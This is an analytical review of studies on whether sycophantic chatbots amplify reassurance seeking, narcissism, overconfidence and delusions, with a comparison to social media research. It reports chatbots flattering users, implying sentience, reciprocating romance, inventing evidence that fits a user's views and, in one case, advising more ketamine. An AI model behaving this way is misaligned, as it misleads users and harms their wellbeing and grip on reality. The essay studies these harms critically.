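Researchers would need to count how often people seek approval or reassurance from every source, including partners, friends, doctors, search engines and chatbots. They would count before giving anyone a chatbot and again after taking it away. If people who had used a flattering chatbot then sought more approval from others than people who had used a neutral one or none, easier access to a chatbot couldn't explain the difference. Comparing people who sought little approval at the start with people who sought a lot would then show whether the flattering chatbot created the tendency or amplified an existing one.

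Suitable questionnaires already exist. Haciomeroglu (2020), in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, gave one to 53 patients with OCD and 591 other people. Researchers could also test behaviour by having participants write a short essay and then choose between hearing what a reader liked about it and how to improve it. If a month of flattery from a chatbot made people choose praise more often, even from a stranger, that would be hard to explain as just a liking for one chatbot.

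Zaboski and colleagues propose comparing similar episodes in the same OCD patient, some where a chatbot gave reassurance and some where a person did. They predict that the urge to ask again will return sooner after the chatbot's reassurance. They also suggest adding limits on AI use to standard treatment for some patients, to see whether those patients improve more than the others.

They warn that patients who lose access to a chatbot may turn to search engines, forums or relatives instead. That would make the therapist's work harder, but it would help researchers judge whether chatbot use had increased a patient's need for reassurance. A patient who asks her family as often as she did before she used chatbots has gone back to an old habit, but if she asks far more often, her need may have grown.

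Ibrahim and colleagues had most of what such a study requires, including random assignment, a neutral chatbot, a group with no chatbot, and surveys before and after. They asked participants where they would go for advice and how well others understood them. They could have tested the claim directly by adding a few questions to the first and last surveys about how often people sought approval from anyone at all.

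## Narcissism and inflated self-views

Evidence about validation-seeking can't show whether chatbots make people narcissistic, because people who want a lot of approval may just be unsure of themselves. Narcissists want approval too, but they also believe they deserve more than others do. The little direct evidence comes from surveys that measured people's personality and chatbot use only once, and from experiments that tested how people rate themselves after talking to a chatbot. The argument that chatbots create narcissism also relies on an analogy with children whose parents overpraise them.

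### What narcissism questionnaires measure

Psychologists distinguish a grandiose and a vulnerable form of narcissism. Grandiose narcissists are openly self-assured and feel superior, while vulnerable narcissists feel just as entitled but are insecure and easily hurt by criticism. A flattering chatbot might appeal to grandiose users as a source of admiration and to vulnerable users as a way to avoid criticism.

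Narcissism is different from high self-esteem. Brad Bushman, who studies narcissism in children, explains in Ohio State University's *How parents may help create their own little narcissists* (2015) that people with high self-esteem think they are as good as others, whereas narcissists think they are better. Someone can be high in one trait and low in the other. When Bushman and his colleagues measured both in 565 Dutch children, the two were only weakly correlated (0.06 to 0.15).

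Self-enhancement and overconfidence are also easy to mistake for narcissism. Self-enhancement means rating oneself more favourably than other people, and overconfidence means being surer of an opinion than the evidence justifies. The table shows the kind of question researchers use for each.

| What researchers measure | Typical question or statement |
|---|---|
| Narcissism | "I tend to expect preferential treatment from others" |
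| Self-esteem | "On the whole, I am satisfied with myself" |
| Self-enhancement | How intelligent are you, compared with the average person? |
| Confidence in an opinion | How certain are you of your view on gun control? |

If a chatbot has just told a woman that her argument about gun control is strong, she may well feel surer of her view and rate her intelligence a little higher. It would be strange if she also began to expect preferential treatment from her colleagues. The narcissism statement concerns a habit of mind she has had for years, and ten minutes of agreement gives her little reason to answer it differently. Even a different answer might reflect only a passing mood.

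A high self-rating of intelligence may be accurate, since about half of all people are more intelligent than the median. Random assignment controls for this by making the groups about equally intelligent. But a study of self-enhancement could still miss vulnerable narcissists, who may rate themselves poorly and yet feel entitled to more.

Narcissistic personality disorder involves "a pervasive pattern of grandiosity", a need for admiration and a lack of empathy. Scientific American's *Too Much Praise Promotes Narcissism* adds that it impairs daily functioning. Researchers disagree about how closely the trait and the disorder are related. *On overvaluing parental overvaluation as the origins of narcissism* (Kealy, Hadjipavlou and Ogrodniczuk, 2015) argues that the two may have different causes, because clinicians often find that narcissistic patients were emotionally deprived as children.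 The Dutch team replied that the disorder is the extreme end of the trait, with no clear break between them. If they are right, small changes in the trait could matter clinically. For example, if 1% of people are above the cut-off for the disorder and scores follow a bell curve, raising everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations would increase that share to about 1.3%.

### Narcissism and problematic use

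The evidence linking narcissism to heavy chatbot use comes mainly from *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* (Kırcaburun, 2026). The Dark Tetrad consists of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude to other people), psychopathy and everyday sadism. Kırcaburun surveyed 677 English-speaking adults, aged 40 on average, who used generative AI several times a week. Participants rated four statements about narcissism from 1 to 9 and completed a version of Hu and colleagues' six-item scale of problematic use.

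Narcissism was the most consistent predictor of problematic use among the four traits, with a correlation of 0.29. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators*, another 2026 paper by Kırcaburun, written with a co-author, found a similar correlation of 0.33. The 0.29 correlation means narcissism accounts for about 8% of the variation in problematic use. Someone one standard deviation above average in narcissism would typically score about 0.22 points higher than average on the five-point scale of problematic use. The average score was only 1.86, and Kırcaburun cautions that the result may mostly describe differences among people without a serious problem.

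The study also gives little support to the idea that narcissistic people use chatbots for flattery. Problematic use was more closely linked to competitiveness, a concern with status and outdoing others (0.41), and to discomfort with uncertainty (0.35). In Kırcaburun's statistical model, the total link between narcissism and problematic use was 0.26, of which 0.16 ran through these other characteristics, mostly competitiveness, leaving 0.10. One of Kırcaburun's suggestions is that narcissistic people use AI to outperform others or look competent at work. A salesman who has a chatbot polish every email to beat his colleagues might score highly on problematic use without asking for praise.

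A one-off survey like this can't show whether narcissism leads to problematic use or the reverse, and something else may explain both. For instance, people who more readily admit unflattering things about themselves would score higher on both questionnaires. Kırcaburun checked for such shared bias and found no sign that it explained everything, but says the check can't rule it out. The survey also left out people who rarely or never use AI, so it can't show whether narcissists are more likely to start using chatbots.

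Kırcaburun found a statistically significant direct link between narcissism and problematic use in men (0.13) but not in women (0.08). The two figures are too close to show a real difference between the sexes, and the questionnaires may not have measured quite the same thing in both.

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures narcissism before people start using a chatbot and again after months of use. Researchers would need such a study to find out whether chatbots change the trait.

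### Feeling better than average after one chat

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that flattery affects how people see themselves. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants more inclined to think they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants also became more extreme in their political views and more certain of them.

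In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with a chatbot that either validated their views, questioned them, or had no special instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

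The third experiment (1,183 people) separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which a sycophantic chatbot usually provides together. Some versions supplied facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed. People's views became more extreme and certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, while their enjoyment came mainly from validation. The greater certainty is therefore poor evidence of vanity, since people who hear only the arguments for their own side have some reason to become more confident, even if a fairer conversation would have given them less reason.

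The rise in self-ratings is harder to explain this way, because arguments about healthcare aren't evidence of how empathetic a person is. But each participant had only one short conversation, so the result reflects how they saw themselves at the time rather than a lasting trait.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same effect in their three-week trial, after twelve conversations instead of one. Self-enhancement was one of their main preregistered outcomes. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves only slightly higher relative to the average person than those who had talked to the neutral one (d = 0.06). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.263). When participants compared themselves with specific people in their lives, the difference was larger but still not statistically significant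 (d = 0.11, p = 0.080). There was also no sign that flattery made them less intellectually humble (d = 0.01).

These results are compatible with flattery having no effect or causing a small increase, but not a large one. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.05 to 0.17 for the average person and −0.01 to 0.23 for people the participants knew.

One possible reason for the difference from Rathje's experiments is the comparison group. A chatbot that contradicts people might make them think less of themselves, which would widen the gap between them and the flattered group. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by using a neutral chatbot. Rathje's cats-and-dogs group wasn't contradicted either, so a difference between it and the flattered group would be stronger evidence that flattery inflates self-views than a difference between the flattered and contradicted groups.

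The topics differed too. A person who hears that her view on immigration is well founded may take it as a compliment to her intelligence. Participants in the three-week trial discussed personal decisions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Hearing that such a decision was understandable may be a relief, but it gives little reason to feel superior. Researchers could test this explanation by having the same chatbot agree with some people about politics and with others about their personal lives.

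The effect may also fade. Suppose one flattering conversation raises self-ratings by 0.2 standard deviations and half of any increase wears off each day. Someone who had such a conversation every other day for three weeks would rate themselves about 0.27 standard deviations above their usual level just after the last one, but only 0.07 above it two days later. Researchers would therefore be more likely to detect the effect if they measured self-ratings right after a conversation than if they waited.

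Fading seems at least as likely as the other explanations, because the trial makes a substantial permanent effect implausible. If each conversation permanently added 0.02 standard deviations, twelve would add 0.24, which is above the upper end of both intervals. A much smaller permanent effect remains possible. For example, a gain of 0.005 per conversation would produce the 0.06 that Ibrahim and colleagues observed. If that gain never slowed, a year of daily conversations would add 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large change. Few psychological effects keep growing like that, but a three-week trial is too short to show when this one would stop.

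### The analogy with overpraised children

*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, proposes that praise from AI can build confidence in the short term, but that repeated, excessive praise leads to overconfidence and unrealistic self-assessment. The closest thing to long-term evidence for this comes from research on parents. *Origins of narcissism in children* (Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues, 2015) studied overvaluation, the belief that one's child is more special and more entitled than other children. Ohio State University describes an earlier study in which parents who overvalued their children tended to claim that the children knew about things the researchers had made up, such as "Queen Alberta" and "The Tale of Benson Bunny".

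The argument that chatbots create narcissism in the same way has four steps:

1. Overvaluation by parents makes children more narcissistic.
2. It does so because children adopt their parents' inflated opinion of them.
3. Chatbots also give users an inflated opinion of themselves to adopt.
4. Teenagers and adults adopt it much as children do.

The evidence that parental overvaluation makes children narcissistic is suggestive. Brummelman and colleagues surveyed 565 Dutch children, aged 7 to 11 at the start, and their parents four times at six-month intervals. Children whose parents overvalued them more tended to be more narcissistic six months later than children who had started at the same level. The standardised coefficient was about 0.07 for both mothers and fathers. This result held when the researchers accounted for the parents' own narcissism, and children's narcissism didn't predict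 later overvaluation. Overvaluation didn't predict self-esteem. Children who felt that their parents were warm towards them had higher self-esteem later, but not more narcissism.

However, the researchers used a cross-lagged model without random intercepts, so lasting differences between families could have produced a false effect. Suppose each score combines a stable level with random fluctuation, and children's narcissism scores correlate at 0.6 from one survey to the next, which is about what the study found. A correlation of only 0.17 between overvaluation and narcissism would then be enough to produce the link of 0.07, even if overvaluation had no effect on narcissism. Brummelman and colleagues also included scores from two surveys earlier, which should remove some of this bias. They found no link from narcissism to later overvaluation, which is also mildly reassuring because the bias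 would tend to create one there too.

Wetzel and Robins (2016) object in *Are parenting practices associated with the development of narcissism?* that the Dutch study didn't separate feelings of superiority from a readiness to exploit people, and didn't adjust for self-esteem. The second objection seems weak, since self-esteem was barely related to narcissism in the Dutch children and overvaluation didn't predict self-esteem. In their own study of 674 Mexican-origin families in California, they found that children with hostile parents at age 12 were more exploitative at 14. No aspect of parenting consistently predicted feelings of superiority, but they didn't measure overvaluation.

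Their result doesn't clearly support the older theory that narcissism is a defence against harsh treatment. They first measured narcissism at 14, so the parents may have been reacting to children who were already exploitative. Between 14 and 16, when the researchers could account for earlier narcissism, parental hostility didn't predict narcissism.

We also don't know whether children become narcissistic by adopting their parents' opinion of them. Brummelman and colleagues asked parents how special they thought their child was, but didn't ask the children how special they thought their parents considered them. Parents who overvalue their children may also give them special treatment, and a boy who never has to wait his turn could learn to feel entitled without anyone telling him he is special. A chatbot can praise its users but can't excuse them from chores. It does give them some special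 treatment by letting them interrupt, change the subject and talk about themselves indefinitely.

A chatbot overvalues a user when it calls her exceptional, but it can agree with her without doing so. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people rate conversations between chatbots and users, and found that uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement were related but distinct. Ibrahim and colleagues designed their chatbot to agree, and Rathje and colleagues told theirs to validate people's perspectives. Neither experiment was designed to test the effect of telling people that they are superior to others.

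*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that 37.5% of chatbot messages in the logs it studied attributed grand significance to the user. One chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In 3.6% of messages, the chatbot claimed that other people admired the user. These messages look much like overvaluation, but the study covered people whose conversations had become delusional, so we can't infer from these figures how often ordinary users receive such messages.

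Adults may also be less impressionable than children, since most have had decades to form an opinion of themselves. Brummelman and colleagues studied children aged 7 to 12 because differences in narcissism first emerge at those ages. Teenagers are a more worrying case. In Wetzel and Robins's study, narcissism at 14 predicted narcissism at 16 with a coefficient of about 0.58, so it was far from fixed.

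The source of the praise probably matters as well. Parents know their child, and the child depends on them, whereas a chatbot's user can work out that it praises everyone. But Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, so many users may not discount the praise as much as they should.

Even if every step of the argument holds, the effect could be small. *Climbing up or falling down*, which used the same narcissism questionnaire with other children, reports a standard deviation of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 3. A link of 0.07 therefore corresponds to about 0.03 points every six months for each standard deviation of overvaluation. The effect could add up over years of overvaluation, but the Dutch study followed the children for only 18 months.

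The argument also doesn't show that chatbots would affect everyone equally, as they would have to if they created narcissism rather than amplifying it. Bushman thinks some children are more susceptible to overvaluation than others. *The Apple of Daddy's Eye* cites research linking inflated praise to narcissistic traits in children with high self-esteem. Self-esteem might therefore moderate the effect, but the effect would count as amplification only if it were larger in children who were already narcissistic.

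If a flattering chatbot raised narcissism steadily by 0.07 standard deviations over six months, the increase after three weeks would be about 0.008, too small for any existing trial to detect. A six-month trial comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one would need about 6,400 people to detect a difference of 0.07 reliably from final scores alone.

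## Which users are affected more

Few trials have tested whether chatbots affect some people more than others. Those that did found almost no differences, but they could reliably detect only large ones. Hardly any tested whether chatbots amplify existing traits, because they rarely compared people by the same trait they measured afterwards.

### Trials that looked for susceptible users

Ibrahim and colleagues chose in advance the user characteristics that might change the effect of flattery. In the three-week trial, these were the strength of people's social networks, their agreeableness and how much they already trusted advice from AI. None of these significantly changed the effect of flattery on any of the four main outcomes. The shorter studies tested other characteristics, such as how often people used AI and how close they were to the person they would normally confide in, and these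 made no significant difference either.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* tested whether psychologically vulnerable people were affected more. Guingrich and Graziano used first-day scores for loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions to divide the 78 people who finished three weeks with Replika into two groups. The 31 vulnerable people reported no greater impact on their social lives than the other 47 (p = 0.40).

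| Study | Characteristics tested | People compared | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Social network, agreeableness, trust in AI advice | about 680 | 0.43 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation, then imagining another with a confidant | Closeness to the confidant | 592 | 0.46 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation | Frequency of AI use, type of confidant | 391 | 0.57 |
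| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Psychological vulnerability | 78 | 0.65 |

The last column is in standard deviations. Its first three values are calculated as if researchers had split people into two halves and compared the effects on each. Using people's full scores on a trait instead would lower the 0.43 to about 0.34.

These differences are large compared with the average effects. In the three-week trial, flattery reduced people's preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot by 0.19 standard deviations. If the whole effect had occurred in the half with weaker social ties, at 0.38 for them and zero for everyone else, a simple comparison of the two halves would still have missed the difference about three times in ten. If the effect had been 0.29 in one half and 0.09 in the other, which is strong amplification by most standards, the comparison would have missed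 the difference about three times in four.

Ibrahim and colleagues say their findings show that sycophancy can affect "even the median user", and cite the lack of moderators (factors that change the size of the effect) in support. Their results are evidence against the idea that sycophancy has a big effect on a large, isolated minority and none on anyone else, but they don't show that it affects everyone about equally.

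If chatbots amplify existing traits, flattery should, for example, inflate self-ratings most in people who already rated themselves highly. The researchers didn't report this test, which would be the most direct one, but they could run it on their existing data because they measured self-enhancement before the trial. They also reported moderators only for the main outcomes, which didn't include satisfaction with real-world social interactions, one of the few things flattery seemed to change.

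In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, most traits made little difference to how strongly flattery affected people's judgement. These null results are somewhat more informative because the average effects were much larger, which would have made big differences between people easier to see. But the experiments measured the effects of only a single reply or conversation.

Larger trials could detect smaller differences. If the five versions of the chatbot in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had equal numbers of users, about 1,600 people used a warm or a cold one, enough to detect a difference of about 0.28 between two halves. The French trial could detect a difference of about 0.13. Its planned comparison of lonelier and less lonely people is the most direct test of amplification that any of these teams designed, because loneliness is both the moderator and the outcome.

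### People who want company

The Replika trial has a second weakness as a test of vulnerability. Guingrich and Graziano asked people how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been for their social lives, then scored only how far the answer was from neutral. Harmful and helpful ratings equally far from neutral got the same score, so the trial could have missed a difference between vulnerable people and others if Replika mostly harmed the first group and helped the second.

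Lonelier people didn't see the chatbot as more humanlike (the correlation was 0.03), although Guingrich and Graziano had predicted they would. But people who began the trial with a stronger desire for company or support did see it as more humanlike (0.40), and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their social lives (0.52). The researchers suggest that loneliness differs from the desire to relieve it, since chronically lonely people may distrust others and stop seeking company. They cite earlier research in which anxiety about attachment was a better predictor than loneliness of seeing objects as humanlike.

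Most of the reported impact was positive. By the last day, the correlation between seeing the chatbot as humanlike and finding it helpful was 0.71. Yet people who saw it as humanlike scored no better or worse on the separate questionnaire about their relationships and social life. Some people may give high ratings to everything. Even among those who played word games, people who attributed more of a mind to the games said the games had affected their social lives more (0.33).

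People also answered the questions about wanting company based on how they felt "right now", so the susceptible group may be people having a lonely day rather than a particular type of person. Seeing a chatbot as humanlike isn't a moderator in the sense used here, because people form that impression while using it.

In the trial by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, Fang and colleagues linked trust in the chatbot and attraction to it with greater emotional dependence. But nobody can be attracted to a particular chatbot before talking to it, so attraction may be an early stage of dependence. If it is, the finding does little to identify who was at risk beforehand.

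### Companionship and small social networks

Surveys have found more differences between users, but one of the best-known findings differs from press accounts. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense chatbot use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks. However, the results of the survey it describes, Zhang and colleagues' study of 1,131 Character.AI users, suggest the opposite.

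In that survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, and the link was stronger in people with smaller networks. The coefficient was 0.25 for someone with an average network, 0.36 for someone whose network was one standard deviation smaller, and 0.14 for someone whose network was one standard deviation larger. Isolated people who used chatbots heavily were still a little worse off than the average user, but they were better off than isolated people who used them lightly. (The measure of intensity included how proud people were of using chatbots, so it may partly reflect enthusiasm.)

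Zhang and colleagues instead describe the same result as a weaker link between having a large social network and higher well-being among heavy users, and suggest that chatbots may reduce the benefits of having friends. Both descriptions fit the numbers equally well.

People who used a chatbot mainly for companionship tended to have lower well-being, but having a small social network didn't clearly strengthen or weaken this link (β = 0.07, p = 0.51). The researchers concluded from a further test that any difference was too small to matter, which they defined as less than 0.10. However, the 95% confidence interval in their results table runs from −0.14 to 0.28, so they seem to have run that test on a different scale. Only about 133 people chose companionship as their main purpose, too few for a precise estimate. When the researchers instead counted everyone who described their chatbot as something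 like a friend or partner, the estimate was 0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.15, which is better evidence against a large difference.

How people used the chatbot seemed to matter more. More intense use went with higher well-being among people who weren't using it mainly for companionship (0.30), but was almost unrelated to well-being among those who were (−0.01). Companionship users who were more willing to disclose personal matters to chatbots had lower well-being (−0.30), while among other users this willingness went with slightly higher well-being (0.08). Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship users from their descriptions of the chatbot instead of their stated main purpose.

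### How selection can look like susceptibility

When people in different groups take up chatbots for different reasons, a survey can make one group look more susceptible even if the chatbots affect nobody.

Suppose using a chatbot doesn't change anyone's well-being. Among people with many friends, half score 8 for well-being and half score 4, and the same is true among people with few friends. People with many friends mostly start using a chatbot for work, so 40% of the high scorers and 40% of the low scorers become heavy users. People with few friends tend to start when they feel low, so 20% of the high scorers and 60% of the low scorers become heavy users.

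| | Heavy users | Light users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many friends | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Few friends | 5 | 6.67 | 1.67 |

A researcher might conclude from this table that chatbots harm isolated people and don't affect anyone else. Adjusting for the number of friends wouldn't help, because the people being compared already have similar numbers of friends.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely both to seek companionship from a chatbot and to use it intensively, which would produce the pattern they found. Existing distress may also explain why some users disclose more, because people in a crisis have more distressing things to disclose. In the chats where users revealed most about themselves, 18.0% of the topics involved suicidal thoughts and 60.8% involved emotional distress.

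Random assignment removes this selection problem. Most of the reported differences between users come from the surveys, and very few come from the trials. Selection could explain this pattern, but so could trials too small to detect the differences.

### Delusions in the chat logs of 19 users

The effects of chatbots may differ most for people prone to delusions, which the American diagnostic manual defines as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that delusions develop in chatbot users when an existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. If only people above some level of vulnerability are at risk, this effect counts as triggering.

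*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* provides the most detailed evidence of what happens in such conversations. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people, some of them through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them. They used a language model to label each message using 28 categories. In a sample they checked by hand, the model's labels matched the human majority 78% of the time.

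By these labels, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Nine people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. Romance may keep people talking, or the most absorbed users may be the most likely to bring it up.

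These logs are weak evidence of who is vulnerable. Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses and included only people whose logs showed signs of delusion, so they can't compare these people with heavy users who stayed well. One user mentioned earlier mental health diagnoses, but others had started by asking for career advice, writing a screenplay or discussing physics. An ordinary start doesn't show that the person was well, since people in early psychosis also write screenplays and ask for career advice.

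The researchers say that delusional experiences occur at low levels in the general population and become a clinical problem when something like isolation reinforces them. If so, there may be no sharp threshold between odd beliefs and illness. A chatbot could amplify existing traits by making slightly odd beliefs somewhat stronger in many people and causing illness in the few who were already close to it.

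### Patients with and without a psychiatric history

Doctors have described cases with quite different histories. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. The chatbot therefore can't have started his illness, though it may have made it worse or harder to treat.

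In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors judged that drugs had brought on the illness and that the chatbot was one of several contributing factors.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who developed delusions with no history of psychosis, though she did have a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Karthik Sarma, one of her psychiatrists, says in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that doctors don't know whether the psychosis or the chatbot use comes first. He and his colleagues are now studying patients' chat logs with researchers at Stanford.

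Some people had no known psychiatric history. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family and, on the chatbot's advice, took more ketamine. Ketamine can make the world seem unreal, so even this case doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect.

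Such cases make it unlikely that chatbots affect only people who already have a psychotic illness. But they don't rule out the possibility that chatbots trigger psychosis in people who were already vulnerable, because a person can be vulnerable without knowing it. Medical records may show nothing unusual before a first psychotic episode.

The number of reported cases can't show whether chatbots cause psychosis. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner's paper appeared. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 adults have a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 100 million chatbot users, that would be 20,000 people a year, and many of them would discuss their new beliefs with a chatbot as they fell ill. A few hundred such cases would therefore be reported even if chatbots had never made anyone psychotic.

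### What patient records show

In the largest search of health records so far, researchers in Denmark looked for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. PsyPost reports that 126 patients' notes mentioned chatbots. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients. Of those 38, PsyPost reports, 11 had worsening delusions. Others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders that seemed to have worsened.

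Thirty-eight patients in 54,000 is about seven in 10,000, but this isn't a measure of risk. Doctors rarely asked about chatbots, so the true number is probably higher. But a note that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT doesn't show that the patient would have been better without it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research, says the research doesn't prove cause and effect. He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to greater awareness among staff.

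Everyone in the study was already a psychiatric patient, so it can't show whether people without a mental illness are at less risk. In the Vanderbilt search, raters thought a chatbot had brought on new symptoms in three previously healthy people. That search covered a general medical centre but counted only patients diagnosed with psychosis. Neither study compared heavy chatbot users with similar people who didn't use chatbots.

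To test triggering, researchers would need to know how often people used chatbots before anyone fell ill, and how vulnerable they were, for instance because a parent had schizophrenia. They could then compare rates of first episodes among heavy and light users with and without such a family history. If heavy use raised the rate only among people with that history, that would support triggering. Østergaard thinks doctors needn't wait for such a study before warning people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That seems reasonable, since the possible harm is severe and advising caution has little downside.

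### Models of a rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue instead that people don't need to be vulnerable to be affected. They simulated conversations between a chatbot and an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She tries to decide whether a statement, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. In the simulation it is true, but she starts out thinking it equally likely to be true or false.

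In each round, she voices an opinion, which is more likely to be whichever one she currently finds more plausible. The chatbot then mentions one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a true item at random. A sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each item that favours the falsehood multiplies its odds by 1.5, and each item that favours the truth divides them by 1.5:

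odds of the falsehood = starting odds × 1.5^(items for the falsehood − items for the truth)

To become 99% sure of the falsehood, the user needs to hear 12 more pieces of evidence for it than against it. This happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot, because most of the evidence favours the truth, but in half of conversations with a fully sycophantic one. If she voices a doubt early on, the sycophantic chatbot gives her evidence that supports it, which makes her more likely to voice it again.

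The researchers then tried two remedies. First, they stopped the chatbot from inventing evidence. This made false certainty less common but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to mention. Second, they made the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic and had the user work out how far to trust it. This helped more, especially against a very sycophantic chatbot, which was easy to spot. But moderate sycophancy still misled some users, even with both remedies combined. Torres's delusion also continued after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

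Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In their model, a user states a guess and the chatbot replies with examples that fit it. Averaged over many users, the probability of each possible answer stays the same:

average belief after the example = belief before the example

The users as a group learn nothing, yet each of them becomes surer of their own guess.

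In one experiment, 557 people had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people guess something like "increase by two". Of those who received further examples from an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples. Telling the chatbot to make people feel intelligent didn't lower the success rate further (11.8% found the rule). The choice of examples seems to have held people back more than praise did.

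In these models, a person can become certain of something false without being irrational, lonely or ill. This can happen whenever her source of information depends on what she already thinks and she doesn't fully correct for that. The models also explain why false beliefs could grow even when the chatbot says only true things.

The model by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues implies that a user's starting belief matters a great deal. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, someone who starts out undecided ends up convinced of the falsehood half the time. Someone who initially gives it a 30% chance ends up convinced about 9% of the time, and someone who gives it a 10% chance does so in fewer than one in 4,000 conversations. Most people would give the idea that they live in a false universe far less than a 10% chance. So the model explains how a chatbot could turn a serious suspicion into certainty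 better than it explains where the suspicion comes from. Illness, drugs or lack of sleep might cause it, or a chatbot might introduce the idea.

The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or doctors to contradict her. She always responds to evidence, so enough of it from impartial sources would change her mind. People with delusions, by definition, hold on to their beliefs despite contrary evidence. The model therefore describes how someone might become convinced of a false theory of physics after weeks of encouragement, but not why some people still believe it after a physicist has shown them the mistake.

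## Comparison with social media and algorithmic feeds

Chatbot research is only a few years old, and most of its trials are too short or too small to settle the main questions. Researchers have asked similar questions about social media for nearly twenty years, often with larger samples. Critics claimed that social media made people narcissistic, that it made them unhappy and was hard to stop using, and that its feed algorithms pushed their political views to extremes. The strength of the evidence differs considerably between these claims.

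### Narcissism

The psychologists Jean Twenge and Keith Campbell made the first claim famous in *The narcissism epidemic* (2009). They argued that one in ten Americans in their twenties had narcissistic personality disorder. They blamed parents and media for encouraging self-esteem and self-promotion, and thought social networking sites made the problem worse. In San Diego State University's *National Poll* (2009), Twenge said students were right about the influence of these sites, because research had shown that "narcissistic people thrive on sites like Facebook". Self-centred people had more friends there and posted more attractive pictures of themselves. That shows Facebook suited narcissists, but not that it made anyone narcissistic.

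The correlation turned out to be small. Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel combined 57 studies of 25,631 people and estimated a correlation of 0.17 between grandiose narcissism and activity on social networks, so narcissism accounts for about 3% of the variation in activity. McCain and Campbell (2018), in *Narcissism and Social Media Use*, found correlations between 0.11 and 0.20 for time spent, status updates, number of friends and pictures of oneself. Campbell also co-wrote the book, but the paper's three explanations mainly concern selection, or why narcissists would be drawn to social media: they can win admiration there, its wide and shallow networks suit their social skills, and they tend to be extraverted.

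Gnambs and Appel couldn't determine whether narcissism or social media use came first. Appel suggested that the two form a "self-reinforcing spiral", according to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft.

Some panel studies seem to support a spiral in which a trait and an online behavior reinforce each other. Pacific Standard's *The Self-Sustaining Spiral of Online Narcissism* describes research led by Daniel Halpern in Chile, in which narcissistic people took more selfies over time and more selfies predicted more narcissism later. But the researchers used an ordinary cross-lagged model, which can easily make a stable correlation look like a spiral.

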